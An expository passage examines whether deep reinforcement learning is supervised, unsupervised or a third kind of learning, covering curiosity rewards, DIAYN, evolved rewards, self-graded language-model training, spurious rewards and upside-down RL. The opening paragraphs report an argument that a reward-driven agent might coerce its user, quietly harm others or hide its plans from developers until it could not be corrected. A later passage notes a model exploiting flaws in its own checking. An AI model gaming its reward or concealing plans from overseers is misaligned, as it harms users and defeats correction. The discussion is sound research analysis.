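One AI alignment researcher agrees with them that future agents will learn mainly from experience, but argues that their plan for rewarding these agents would fail. Even a sophisticated choice of weights by the network for a hundred measurements doesn't help if a powerful agent could exploit every possible combination. An agent rewarded for fitness readings might force its user to exercise. When developers notice such problems now, they edit the reward and train again, but a sufficiently capable agent could foresee the correction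 and hide its plans until nobody could stop it. The researcher thinks that a safe reward function probably exists but that nobody yet knows how to write one.

Silver and Sutton present their scheme as a sketch, and the reply is also an argument without an experiment. Its most drastic conclusion depends on agents that can plan ways to get around their own developers. The weakness it identifies in the outer loop is more general, because users can only complain about behaviour they have noticed. In the fitness example, the user noticed the lost sleep and complained, but if the agent had quietly harmed someone else to improve the readings, the user might have reported being satisfied.

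The idea has attracted a lot of investment. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with first-round funding reported at around a billion dollars.

### What remains human in each case

None of these systems needs a person to judge its attempts one by one, but they leave different parts of the work to people:

| Case | Who sets the task | Who or what checks the result | Human examples of how to do it |
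|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind, using the existing goal of Go | Code that applies a scoring convention | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek, using exam and contest problems | Code that applies answer keys and tests | None chosen for the task, but many in the text it first learned from |
| AlphaProof | DeepMind, using problems written by people | Lean's kernel | About 300,000 proof steps |
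| Training with rubrics | The developer and hired experts | A language model that applies the experts' criteria | Often, from the same experts |
| "Era of Experience" proposal | The user | Instruments, weighted by a network that responds to the user | Not required |

The best evidence for calling deep reinforcement learning "unsupervised" is in the last column. AlphaGo Zero had no human examples and played better without them, so people don't have to show a learner how to do a task, or even know how to do it well. The evidence against is in the task column. Every entry there names somebody who wanted a particular result, and a different goal would have required a different reward. The column would be empty only for a learner whose reward doesn't refer to any task.

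## Learning without a task reward

Some deep RL systems use **unsupervised reinforcement learning**, which means they train on a reward that doesn't refer to any task. This approach is the most direct test of whether a reward has to contain human judgement about a task.

Systems that learn without a task reward still need a reward, called an **intrinsic reward**. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this as a reward that depends only on the agent's observations over its lifetime. A game's score, by contrast, is an extrinsic reward because it reflects somebody's idea of the task.

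A person still writes the formula for an intrinsic reward. Yu and colleagues sort rewards by source into human and AI, and they list the main intrinsic reward methods under "human". They are right about who writes the formula, but judged by its source, an intrinsic reward is supervision only if its formula depends on the task.

### Curiosity as prediction error

A curious agent, in the technical sense, earns a reward when it fails to predict what happens next. One network, φ, turns each picture x into a short list of numbers, called features. Another, f, takes the current picture and action and predicts the features of the next picture. The reward is the squared error of that prediction:

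rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

This is a special case of the formula −log p(φ(xₜ₊₁) | xₜ, aₜ), which is large when the agent gave the outcome a low probability.

Suppose the phone robot has a single feature, brightness. On its first trip round a corner, it predicts 0.5 and measures 0.9, so its reward, the squared error, is 0.16. After a few visits it predicts 0.85 and earns only 0.0025, so it can earn more by going somewhere else. The formula would be the same if the robot's builders wanted it to find damp.

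Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game scores only to measure the results. Agents with learned features outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents whose φ kept its random starting parameters did so in 70%. Outscoring random play is a weak test, but in some games the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels.

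In Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, which disappear and give points when hit. Each hit leaves a more irregular wall, which is harder to predict, so hitting bricks earns both points and curiosity reward. In games where exploring has little to do with scoring, a curious agent can do worse than random play.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in so many games because designers lay them out to lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, the agent gets some human judgement about progress through the environment, even though the reward contains none. An office building isn't laid out this way, so a curious phone robot might spend as long in the basement as at the window.

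### What the end of an episode gives away

Burda and colleagues also hid the signal that an episode had ended, because it can leak information about the score. In Breakout, for example, an agent that earns 1 for every step it stays alive will get a high score without seeing any points. The pole-balancing task works the same way.

Curiosity would have had the same problem, because its reward is a squared prediction error, which is never negative. An agent whose rewards stop at death therefore has a reason to stay alive, whatever it is curious about. To remove this incentive, the team treated death as an ordinary transition and kept counting the rewards that came after it. The agents still tended to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

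Rewarding prediction error has its own weakness, because practice cannot make a random outcome predictable. If a television shows one of eight channels at random whenever the agent presses a button, even a perfect model gives each channel a probability of 1/8. By the general formula, every press then earns a reward of log 8, or about 2.08, forever. Burda and colleagues put such a television in a maze of nine rooms where reaching the goal earned an extra reward. Without the television, agents given both the prediction-error and goal rewards usually learned to reach the goal every time, while agents given only the goal reward never found it. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually succeeded. The formula does not distinguish a television from a new room, so a designer who wants the agent to treat them differently has to add that distinction.

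### DIAYN and skills that a classifier can tell apart

A curious agent learns one policy. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method, known as DIAYN, that learns many policies at once. At the start of each episode the program draws a number z at random, and the policy acts according to that number throughout. Each z is a "skill". A second network, the discriminator q, looks at the states the agent visits and guesses which skill is running. The reward is

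r = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the chance of drawing that skill. With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25. If the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 0.25, it has learned nothing from the state and the reward is 0. At 0.9 the reward is 1.28, and at 0.05 it is −1.61. Each skill therefore earns more by going where the others don't, and the discriminator improves as they separate. A further term encourages each skill to act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable.

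A simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to flip and to fall over. A one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop and dive. A four-legged robot learned to walk along many curved paths, but never in a straight line. In pole balancing and another classic test problem, some of the learned skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward.

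Somebody still has to find those skills, which Eysenbach and colleagues did by measuring every skill with the task reward and picking the best. Choosing one of 64 skills this way would supply up to 6 bits of information about what the user wants. They then trained the chosen skill further on the task reward, and it learned faster than a network starting from random parameters. Their comparison leaves out the practice that went into learning the skills, on the assumption that it takes negligible resources or that many tasks will share it.

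Human judgement can also enter earlier. For a task in which the four-legged robot had to walk to a series of points, Eysenbach and colleagues gave the discriminator only the position of the robot's centre of mass. Skills then had to differ in where the robot went rather than in how its legs moved, and results improved. They call this a way of "incorporating supervision".

Whether to include the term −log p(z) can depend on the task, even though the term is the same for every skill. Without it, the reward can never be positive. An agent whose skill the discriminator recognises with probability 0.9 would lose 0.11 on every step and do best to end the episode at once. With the term included, the agent would gain 1.28 per step and do best to keep going. Eysenbach and colleagues note that a designer can drop the term for tasks such as mountain car, where a car has to get up a hill and the episode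 should end quickly. That choice puts a small amount of information about the task into a reward that otherwise has none.

### How much task reward agents still need

In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) compared eight leading methods on twelve control tasks. Each agent first practised with an intrinsic reward, then adapted to a task using an extrinsic one. The methods made progress but did not solve the benchmark. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) later reported near-optimal results on the version where agents see only images. It also warned that the environment is almost identical in both phases, which makes adaptation easier than it would be elsewhere.

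Both studies kept the second phase. Practice without a task reward can reduce the amount of task reward an agent needs, but the agent still needs some to find out which task somebody wants done.

### Rewards that evolution could produce

Animals have rewards that no engineer wrote, such as the pleasure of eating. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this observation into a search at two levels. In the inner search, an agent lives one lifetime in an environment E and learns from a reward function r, which produces a history h. In the outer search, a fitness function F scores that history, and the program looks for the reward with the highest average fitness across environments:

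r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h)

Their first experiment used the hungry-and-thirsty problem that Booth and colleagues later gave to their experts. Fitness rose by 1 for every step on which the agent wasn't hungry, and water added nothing. The program tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fed and thirsty | 1.0 |
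| Fed and not thirsty | 0.5 |
| Hungry and not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the important difference is between the last two rows, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward that beat the best fitness-only reward penalized thirst. If the reward for avoiding thirst was too large, the agent didn't eat often enough. One of the human experts made this mistake. The obvious reward, 1 when fed and 0 when hungry, did very poorly with this learner. Singh and colleagues suspect that the learner explored too little without negative rewards, which make untried actions look better than familiar ones. The search had therefore fitted the reward to the learner as well as to the task.

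In the second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one version the food appeared only in the second half of the agent's life. The best of 54,000 rewards penalized hunger slightly less when the agent opened a box. Agents with this reward opened boxes for 10,000 steps before there was any food, and could eat as soon as it appeared. An observer might call this play, although no one had written a reward for play.

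No person judged any of these reward functions, but Singh and colleagues wrote F. If they had counted steps without thirst instead, the search would have favoured a different reward. Supervision by source is still present, but it enters through F instead of the reward function.

*Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) removes that level too. Each simulated agent inherits a reward function from its parent and uses it to learn. Whether an agent reproduces or dies depends on its own age and energy, so no central program ranks the population. This is a good candidate for the exception that Mathewson asked for, a reward that doesn't come from a person's idea of good behaviour. People wrote the rules for energy, birth and death to create a world, not to get a particular job done. Anyone who wanted the agents to do a particular job would have to arrange the rules so that doing it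 kept them alive, and those rules would then serve as a fitness function. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly contrasts AI research, where engineers provide the rewards, with animals, whose rewards ultimately come from evolution.

### Language models that grade themselves

Verifiable rewards for maths usually need an answer key. In 2025 several groups tried to train language models without one.

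*TTRL* (2025) replaces the answer key with a majority vote. The model answers a question many times, and the program gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that reached the most common answer and 0 to the rest. If eight attempts produce 12 five times, 15 twice and 7 once, the five that gave 12 get the reward, whether or not 12 is right. The model trains directly on the test questions, without their answers. *TTRL* reports that the trained model can become more accurate than the votes it started from, and comes close to the accuracy of a model trained on the real answers.

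Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), doesn't compare answers at all. It rewards a response y to a question x for the model's confidence while writing it:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) Σₜ KL(U ‖ π(·|x, y₍<ₜ₎))

Here |y| is the number of tokens, U gives every possible next token the same probability, and KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from U. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% give a reward of 0, 90% and 10% give 0.51, and 99% and 1% give 1.61. Intuitor uses this number as the reward in GRPO, replacing the result of a check that GRPO would normally use.

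A developer who wanted to train a model for chemistry instead of maths could keep either formula but would have to choose different questions. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits maths much better than essays. Both methods assume that a model's common or confident answers tend to be right, which depends on what the model learned beforehand from human text.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what such rewards do to a model. Suppose that the majority answer has probability p, and that the usual penalty for moving away from the current policy has weight β. The best policy for that round gives the majority answer a probability of

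p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Each real update achieves only part of this increase. He and his colleagues prove that the probability still approaches 100%, provided that the majority answer stays the same and each update raises its probability. The final model produces only responses that the original model could already write and that end in the original majority answer. They call this "sharpening", which helps if the majority answer was right but entrenches the error if it was wrong.

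### Random rewards and wrong answers

If training mostly sharpens what a model already does, a reward might not need to be right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on a set of 500 maths problems. These are the gains from five kinds of reward:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
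| The majority answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers, and spurious rewards almost never helped the Llama models. When Shao and colleagues reran TTRL on ten models, it worked well on the Qwen models but often produced no gain on the others.

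The researchers attribute much of the difference to the fact that Qwen2.5-Math often writes a Python program as part of its reasoning, then predicts the output without being able to run the code. The table shows how often each model did this before training, how accurate it was with and without code, and how its score changed when the researchers made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python".

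| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Change when told to use Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |

Rewarding answers by coin flip raised the share of code in the larger Qwen2.5-Math model's answers to 95.6%. When the model trained on correct answers, the share rose and then fell as it got better at reasoning in words, so it seems to have learned something more from them. OLMo2-7B-SFT, which writes code badly, got worse when it trained on wrong answers, but the model gained 5.5 points when the reward also required an answer without Python.

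Rewarding answers by coin flip shouldn't favour any habit, because it pushes each one up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to GRPO's cap on how far a probability can move in one round. If the cap is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, so the cap never blocks increases, but it does block decreases below 0.72. Likely tokens therefore tend to become likelier. Without the cap, training on coin flips didn't reproduce the improvement in 650 steps, and performance in repeated runs rose or fell by chance.

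Other researchers dispute parts of this account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that capped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that the results of such studies should at least beat those of careful prompting alone. Shao and colleagues found that the starting score was very sensitive to the prompt and that even meaningless placeholder text could raise it.

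Familiarity with the test problems probably contributed too. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models' training data, rewards other than the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that on newly made problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in Qwen models that seem to switch them from reasoning to recalling an answer. But spurious rewards also improved a Llama model in *Mirage or Method?* (2025), on two kinds of task that it already did well. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the studies use different prompts, models and caps, and the question remains open.

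A reward set by coin flip involves no human judgement, so it is the clearest case of a reward without human supervision. It also carries no information about what the model should learn. The model improved only in a habit it had picked up from earlier training, and the researchers needed an answer key to detect the improvement.

### When self-grading collapses

He et al. trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 maths problems, using the majority vote among its own answers as the reward. At first it matched or beat a model trained on the correct answers. Later in training, its answers agreed with each other more and more, while its accuracy fell. They tuned four settings across five such rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. With the most stable settings, the collapse came after about 1,000 steps.

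The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Each extra token makes the product smaller, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others averaged the model's uncertainty over the whole answer, and the model could lower that average by repeating itself. The majority vote and Intuitor's reward deteriorated most slowly.

To see whether training ever corrected a mistake, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using one of the uncertainty rewards. The model's usual answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only three. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave.

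Training on 32 or 128 problems didn't cause a collapse, while training on 512 or more did. In one experiment, the model improved on two other maths tests even though the majority answer was wrong on nearly all of the 32 training problems. He et al. think that training on so few problems changes the model only locally, so its wrong answers don't spread. This makes TTRL's use of a small test set more reasonable than training on a large collection.

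More attempts per question can't fix a wrong majority. Suppose a model answers 15 on 60% of its attempts and 12 on 30%, and the right answer is 12. With eight attempts, 12 may win the vote by luck, but with a thousand, 15 will almost certainly win. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the variation caused by too few attempts from the bias of the majority itself. Their method makes training more cautious where the vote could easily have gone the other way, and it matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 settings. However, they say the bias is generally impossible to identify without external supervision. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts only strong majorities as correct and uses the votes to rule out unlikely answers. This helps when the vote is close, but not when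 most attempts agree on the same mistake.

### Problems that a model sets for itself

He and colleagues see more promise in checks that don't depend on the model's confidence. They tried a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 26 from 3, 5 and 7. The solution, 3 × 7 + 5, takes some searching to find but is easy to check. The model checked its own solutions, and after an early period in which it exploited mistakes in the checking, its real success rate continued to rise. However, one model learned with one version of the checking instructions and failed with another, so the person who wrote the instructions affected the reward.

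*Absolute Zero* (2025) has the model write the problems as well. Each is built from a short program, an input and an output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. For a program that doubles a number and adds 1, it might have to work out that 3 gives 7. A computer runs each program to check that it works, is safe and gives the same result every time. Running the program also produces the correct answers. The model then practises on these problems and proposes new ones.

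Nobody writes questions or answers during Absolute Zero's training, and the computer's checks don't become less reliable as the model becomes more confident. Yet by the change-of-task test, its reward contains more human judgement than a majority vote does. A developer who wanted a model to draft contracts could keep the voting or curiosity formula unchanged, but would have to replace Absolute Zero's problems and find another way to check the answers. People decided that the model should practise predicting and writing programs, fixed the three kinds of problem, and chose a starting model that had already learned from human text.

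## Whether deep reinforcement learning belongs with supervised learning

Running one of Absolute Zero's programs produces the correct answer. Absolute Zero could have trained the model on those answers as labels, but used them to compute rewards instead. If the same answer can serve either purpose, supervised learning and deep RL may seem to differ only superficially. The critics' argument could make deep RL a kind of supervised learning only with an added premise about human judgement. A mathematical argument for the same conclusion doesn't involve human judgement and depends on whether one kind of training can be rewritten as the other.

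### From labels to rewards

Any supervised task can become a reinforcement learning task. The designer takes the loss and changes its sign, so that a smaller error earns a higher reward:

r = −L(y, h(x))

For example, a learner could look at one of the surveyor's 500 floor plans, mark a spot, and receive a reward of minus the squared distance to the surveyor's mark. It could then improve by trial and error without seeing that mark.

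Barto and Dietterich describe this conversion but say it is unclear why anyone would want it, because it makes the problem harder. A reward of −25 shows only that the right spot is 5 metres from the guess, so the spot could be anywhere on a circle around the guess. The designer already has a label that gives the exact spot but withholds it from the learner.

### From rewards to labels

Barto and Dietterich write of the opposite conversion, from reinforcement learning to supervised learning, that "in general, there is no way to do this." A supervised learner tries to reproduce the right outputs across all the inputs it is likely to encounter, while a reinforcement learner looks for the input with the highest reward.

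Treating each reward as a label doesn't get round this, because the network with the lower supervised loss can choose the worse action. Suppose the phone robot records the signal at many spots, trains a network h to predict the readings, and goes wherever h is highest. If four spots have true readings of 1, 2, 4 and 5, a network that predicts 1, 2, 4.6 and 4.5 has an average squared error of only 0.15, but it sends the robot to the third spot. Another network predicts 0, 0, 0 and 1 and sends the robot to the fourth spot, which is the best, despite an average squared error of 9.25. Barto and Dietterich mention research that instead requires h to put the spots in the right order, but they don't regard that as equivalent to supervised learning either.

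Many deep RL algorithms also train a value network on what look like labelled examples. Suppose the network values position 3 in the corridor at 0.3 and position 4 at 0.5, and the robot moves from 3 to 4 for a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, the target for position 3 is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and training reduces the squared difference between 0.3 and 0.45. The arithmetic is the same as in supervised regression, but the 0.45 comes from the network's own estimate for position 4, discounted by one step, rather than from a teacher. Any error in that estimate carries over into the target.

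Tasks with a sequence of decisions raise a further problem, which Barto and Dietterich illustrate with steering a car. Suppose a network learns from an expert driver's examples and picks the right action 99.99% of the time. At ten decisions a second, it makes a mistake about every 17 minutes. A mistake might put the right-hand wheels off the road, a situation missing from the training data because the expert never drove there. The network hasn't learned to recover and may crash. Barto and Dietterich conclude that supervised learning can't solve reinforcement learning problems "even with a perfect teacher".

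That conclusion is a little too strong, because a teacher can also label the unfamiliar situations a learner gets into. In an imitation method called DAgger, an expert gives the right action at each step while the learner is partly in control. The labels can then cover the learner's mistakes, but most deep RL tasks have no expert who can supply them.

### One step with a label and one with a reward

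Deep reinforcement learning most resembles supervised learning in a single update. Suppose a network chooses among three actions. It gives each a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first action is correct.

With a label, training raises log p₁, the log probability of the correct action. The gradient on the three scores is 1 − p₁ for the correct action and −p for each of the others:

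(0.8, −0.5, −0.3)

With a reward of 1 for the correct action and 0 for the others, the learner has to try an action before it receives a reward. The table shows the policy-gradient update for each attempt, both in its plain form and with the average reward of 0.2 subtracted as a baseline.

| Action tried | Chance | Plain update | Update with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (correct) | 0.2 | (0.8, −0.5, −0.3) | (0.64, −0.40, −0.24) |
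| Second | 0.5 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.04, −0.10, 0.06) |
| Third | 0.3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0.04, 0.10, −0.14) |
| Average | | (0.16, −0.10, −0.06) | (0.16, −0.10, −0.06) |

Both averages are exactly 0.2 times the label's gradient, so with the same network, the scores move in the same direction on average, but five times more slowly.

The learner gets less information from a reward than it would from a label. In the plain version, it learns nothing from four attempts in five. With the baseline, a failed attempt at the second action raises the score of the third, which is also wrong, by more than it raises the score of the correct one. This happens because the update reflects only that the second action did worse than average. A label would have lowered the third action's score immediately.

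The directions also agree only because there is a single question. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward raises p, the probability of success, while supervised learning raises log p. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p. If a model answers one question correctly 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, supervised learning weights their log p gradients equally, but reinforcement learning gives the first 90 times as much weight as the second. Summed over many questions, the two updates can point in quite different directions.

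### Extra attempts in place of a label

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also shows how to close this gap. Ordinary policy-gradient training makes N attempts, adds up the updates from the successful ones and divides by N. The paper's method, MaxRL, divides by the number of successes instead.

In the three-action example, every success gives the label's gradient, so the average over the successes is exactly that gradient. If no attempt succeeds, the update is zero. With N attempts, the average update is therefore the label's gradient multiplied by the chance of at least one success, 1 − 0.8ᴺ. This is 20% of the gradient for one attempt, 36% for two and 89% for ten, and it approaches 100% as N grows. For a lock with 100,000 possible codes, reaching 90% would take about 230,000 attempts.

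The best mathematical argument for grouping some deep RL with supervised learning concerns models trained on maths problems with an answer key. The training goal can be described as raising the log probability of the correct answer, which is also the goal in supervised learning. On this view, developers use reinforcement learning as a workaround because the model writes out its reasoning by sampling one token after another, and they can't calculate a gradient through those random draws. MaxRL outperformed the standard methods in all the paper's tests, and on maths problems it made sampling several answers from the trained model up to 20 times more efficient than GRPO did.

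The argument applies to the answer but not to the reasoning. MaxRL averages over the model's own successful attempts, and nobody has supplied correct reasoning for it to copy. MaxRL also requires a reward that marks each attempt as a success or a failure. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with such a reward, the chance of success determines the entire distribution of rewards. The simulated walker has no comparable chance of success, because its reward rises with speed and no speed counts as correct.

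Other researchers rewrite supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model trains on example answers, as reinforcement learning. *GFT* (2026) derives it as a special case of reinforcement learning with a sparse reward for matching the expert's answer, weighted by the inverse of the answer's probability. In the three-action example, the weighted reward for the first action is 1/0.2 = 5. The model picks that action with probability 0.2, so the average update is 5 × 0.2 = 1 times the label's gradient. The formula describes a learner that is rewarded only when it happens to produce the expert's answer, but in practice fine-tuning takes the answer from the expert's data.

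*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves a weaker link, following earlier work by Qin and Springenberg. Training a model on only its successful answers, used as labels, raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The proof uses the fact that u is always at least 1 + log u, where u is the new probability of an answer divided by the old one. Suppose a model gives the one correct answer 20% of the time and training doubles this. The true success rate is then 40%, and the lower bound is 0.2 × (1 + log 2), or about 34%. Training on successful answers therefore tends to increase the reward, provided the model already produces some.

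These formal links don't make the two methods interchangeable. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) surveys several attempts to unify them, but it also cites a comparison on text and images and summarises the result as "SFT memorizes while RL generalizes".

### Policy gradients as weighted classification

Deep reinforcement learning and supervised learning can also have similar loss functions. A classifier with labels Y and predicted probabilities Ŷ minimises −Σ Y log Ŷ. A policy-gradient method minimises −Σ R log π(a|s), where R is the return. Benhamou and Saltiel (2020), in *Similarities between policy gradient methods in reinforcement and supervised learning*, conclude that policy-gradient reinforcement learning is a classification problem with returns in place of labels.

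The formulas match, and programmers can use the same code for both. But R is only a weight, and the action a that the policy happened to choose takes the place of the correct class.

Benhamou and Saltiel tested the idea on a program that could buy Facebook shares, sell them or do nothing each day, given the last ten daily returns. Their classification method did reasonably well over 1,664 days of price data, but they point out that the task was easy because the share price had risen so much that buying and holding was the best strategy. They also stress that the program's trades did not affect the price. This means anyone with the price record can work out what all three actions would have earned on a given day, whereas a robot sees only the result of the move it makes. The good data for the trading program therefore come from the market's history.

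The idea of turning results into labels is much older. In *Punish/Reward*, Widrow, Gupta and Maitra (1973) trained a simple adaptive system to play blackjack. After a win, they trained it with each of its decisions as the correct response, and after a loss, with the opposite of each decision. The system came close to the best known strategy with no prior knowledge of the game or its aim.

Using wins and losses to label decisions works when there are two options, such as taking another card or stopping, because after a loss the other option can be labeled correct. With three or more options, a loss doesn't show which of the others to choose. Even with two, the labels are often wrong, since a player can make the right decision and still lose the hand. Training has to average out these errors over many games.

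### Supervised learning on "good data"

Ben Eysenbach, one of the researchers behind DIAYN, later helped to develop a more general version of this idea. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, describe reinforcement learning as a search for two things at once, a good policy and good data. Write q(τ) for the probability of episode τ in the data set and π(τ) for its probability under the policy. For positive returns R(τ), the logarithm of the expected return is always at least

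E_q[log R(τ)] − KL(q ‖ π)

where KL measures how far the data set is from what the policy would produce. An algorithm can raise this bound in two alternating steps:

1. **Improve the data.** With the policy fixed, the best q gives each episode a weight proportional to π(τ) × R(τ).
2. **Improve the policy.** With the data fixed, the best policy is the one most likely to produce them. Finding it is ordinary supervised learning, in which the network copies the actions in the data set.

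Suppose the three actions have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0. Multiplying each probability by its reward gives 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Scaling these products to add up to 1 gives the weights in the data set, which are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. If the policy learns to match them exactly, the next round gives 0.91, 0.09 and 0. Each policy step is supervised, yet the policy moves towards the action with the highest reward.

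The blog post's title therefore holds for step 2. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that step 1 is the hard part, unless an expert has already provided examples. They list several ways to do it. A program can run a slightly randomised version of the policy and keep the best 10% of its episodes, plan better episodes with a separate search, or give more weight to old high-return episodes. In all three, the reward determines which data are good. If a designer reversed the reward, the same supervised step would copy the worst episodes.

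A program can get good data more easily if it has many possible goals. A robot that was supposed to reach the window but ended up at the lift has still produced a correct example of how to reach the lift. The program can relabel the episode with the lift as the goal and train on it as a success. Every attempt then provides a valid label for some goal, but whether any of the attempts help the robot reach the window depends on where it has been.

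### Upside-down reinforcement learning

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, applies the same technique to rewards. The network takes the state, a desired reward and a time limit as inputs and outputs an action, instead of predicting rewards. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) condenses the method into one loss, (a − π(s, r))², where a is the action the learner took in state s before it earned reward r.

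In the corridor, a robot that starts at position 3 and goes left twice ends in the lift with a reward of 0. A robot that goes right twice reaches the window and earns 1. These runs supply two training examples:

- At position 3, to earn 0 in 2 steps, go left.
- At position 3, to earn 1 in 2 steps, go right.

Both are true, even though the first run failed. After training, the user asks for a reward of 1 in 2 steps, and the robot goes right. A program can take an example from any stretch of a run, so one run of 1,000 steps yields about half a million examples.

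*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) presents a working method for converting reinforcement learning into supervised learning, in answer to Barto and Dietterich's claim that this is impossible. The method matched or beat some standard algorithms on certain tasks. The trained agents could also aim for a lower score on request, which an ordinary policy can't do.

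This version produces its own data, starting with random actions. It keeps the episodes with the highest returns, trains on them, and then requests a slightly higher return. If the best episodes have an average return of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, it requests a return between 100 and 120. Srivastava and colleagues warn that choosing these requests poorly can slow learning or stop it altogether. The supervised step is thus only one part of a trial-and-error loop that still needs a reward function to score each episode. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the method has worked best in offline RL, where the learner trains on recorded behaviour from someone else's exploration.

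The conversion also has a flaw when results depend partly on luck. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this flaw with two states and two actions. One can picture a red and a green button, each of which lights the lamp of its own colour 60% of the time and the other lamp 40% of the time. Users ask for each colour equally often. The best policy is always to press the matching button, which succeeds 60% of the time.

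Suppose the learner begins by pressing both buttons equally often. Looking back at the times the red lamp came on, it finds that it had pressed red in 60% of them and green, by luck, in the other 40%. Supervised learning reproduces those proportions, so when a user asks for red, the learner presses red only 60% of the time. Its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. More practice doesn't help, because the next batch of data has the same proportions. Even a learner that starts with the best policy falls to 52% after one round. Each label correctly records which button the learner pressed before the lamp came on, but that button isn't always the best one for lighting it.

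Schmidhuber, a co-author of the 2022 paper, had proposed the simple version only for environments without randomness. For environments with randomness, he suggested asking for an *expected* reward, which the program would first have to estimate with methods from traditional reinforcement learning. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that the simple version finds the best policy in environments without randomness and, under certain conditions, comes close to it when there is very little randomness. The proofs cover small environments with unlimited data. Upside-down learning is therefore a counterexample to "there is no way to do this" for a limited class of tasks, but the claim still holds "in general".

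### Teachers, critics and a third category

Textbook writers have never agreed on where to put reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the standard one, treat it as a third category alongside supervised and unsupervised learning, and allow that there may be others. They separate it from supervised learning because a supervisor would have to provide examples that are correct and cover all the situations the learner will face. This is often impractical for tasks that involve interaction, and in unfamiliar territory the learner has only its own experience to go on. They separate it from unsupervised learning because the learner is trying to maximise a reward, and finding hidden structure in its experience doesn't achieve that by itself. They also note that the conflict between exploring and exploiting doesn't arise in the pure forms of the other two.

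Simon Haykin's textbook on neural networks divides learning into two main categories, with a teacher and without one, and puts reinforcement learning in the second alongside unsupervised learning. Teaching notes from Mustansiriyah University and the slides in Mendez-Vazquez's *Introduction to Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2019) use the same scheme. In Haykin's scheme, a teacher knows the right output. The designer of a reward function usually doesn't, so "without a teacher" is accurate, though a reader could easily take it to mean that nobody guided the learning.

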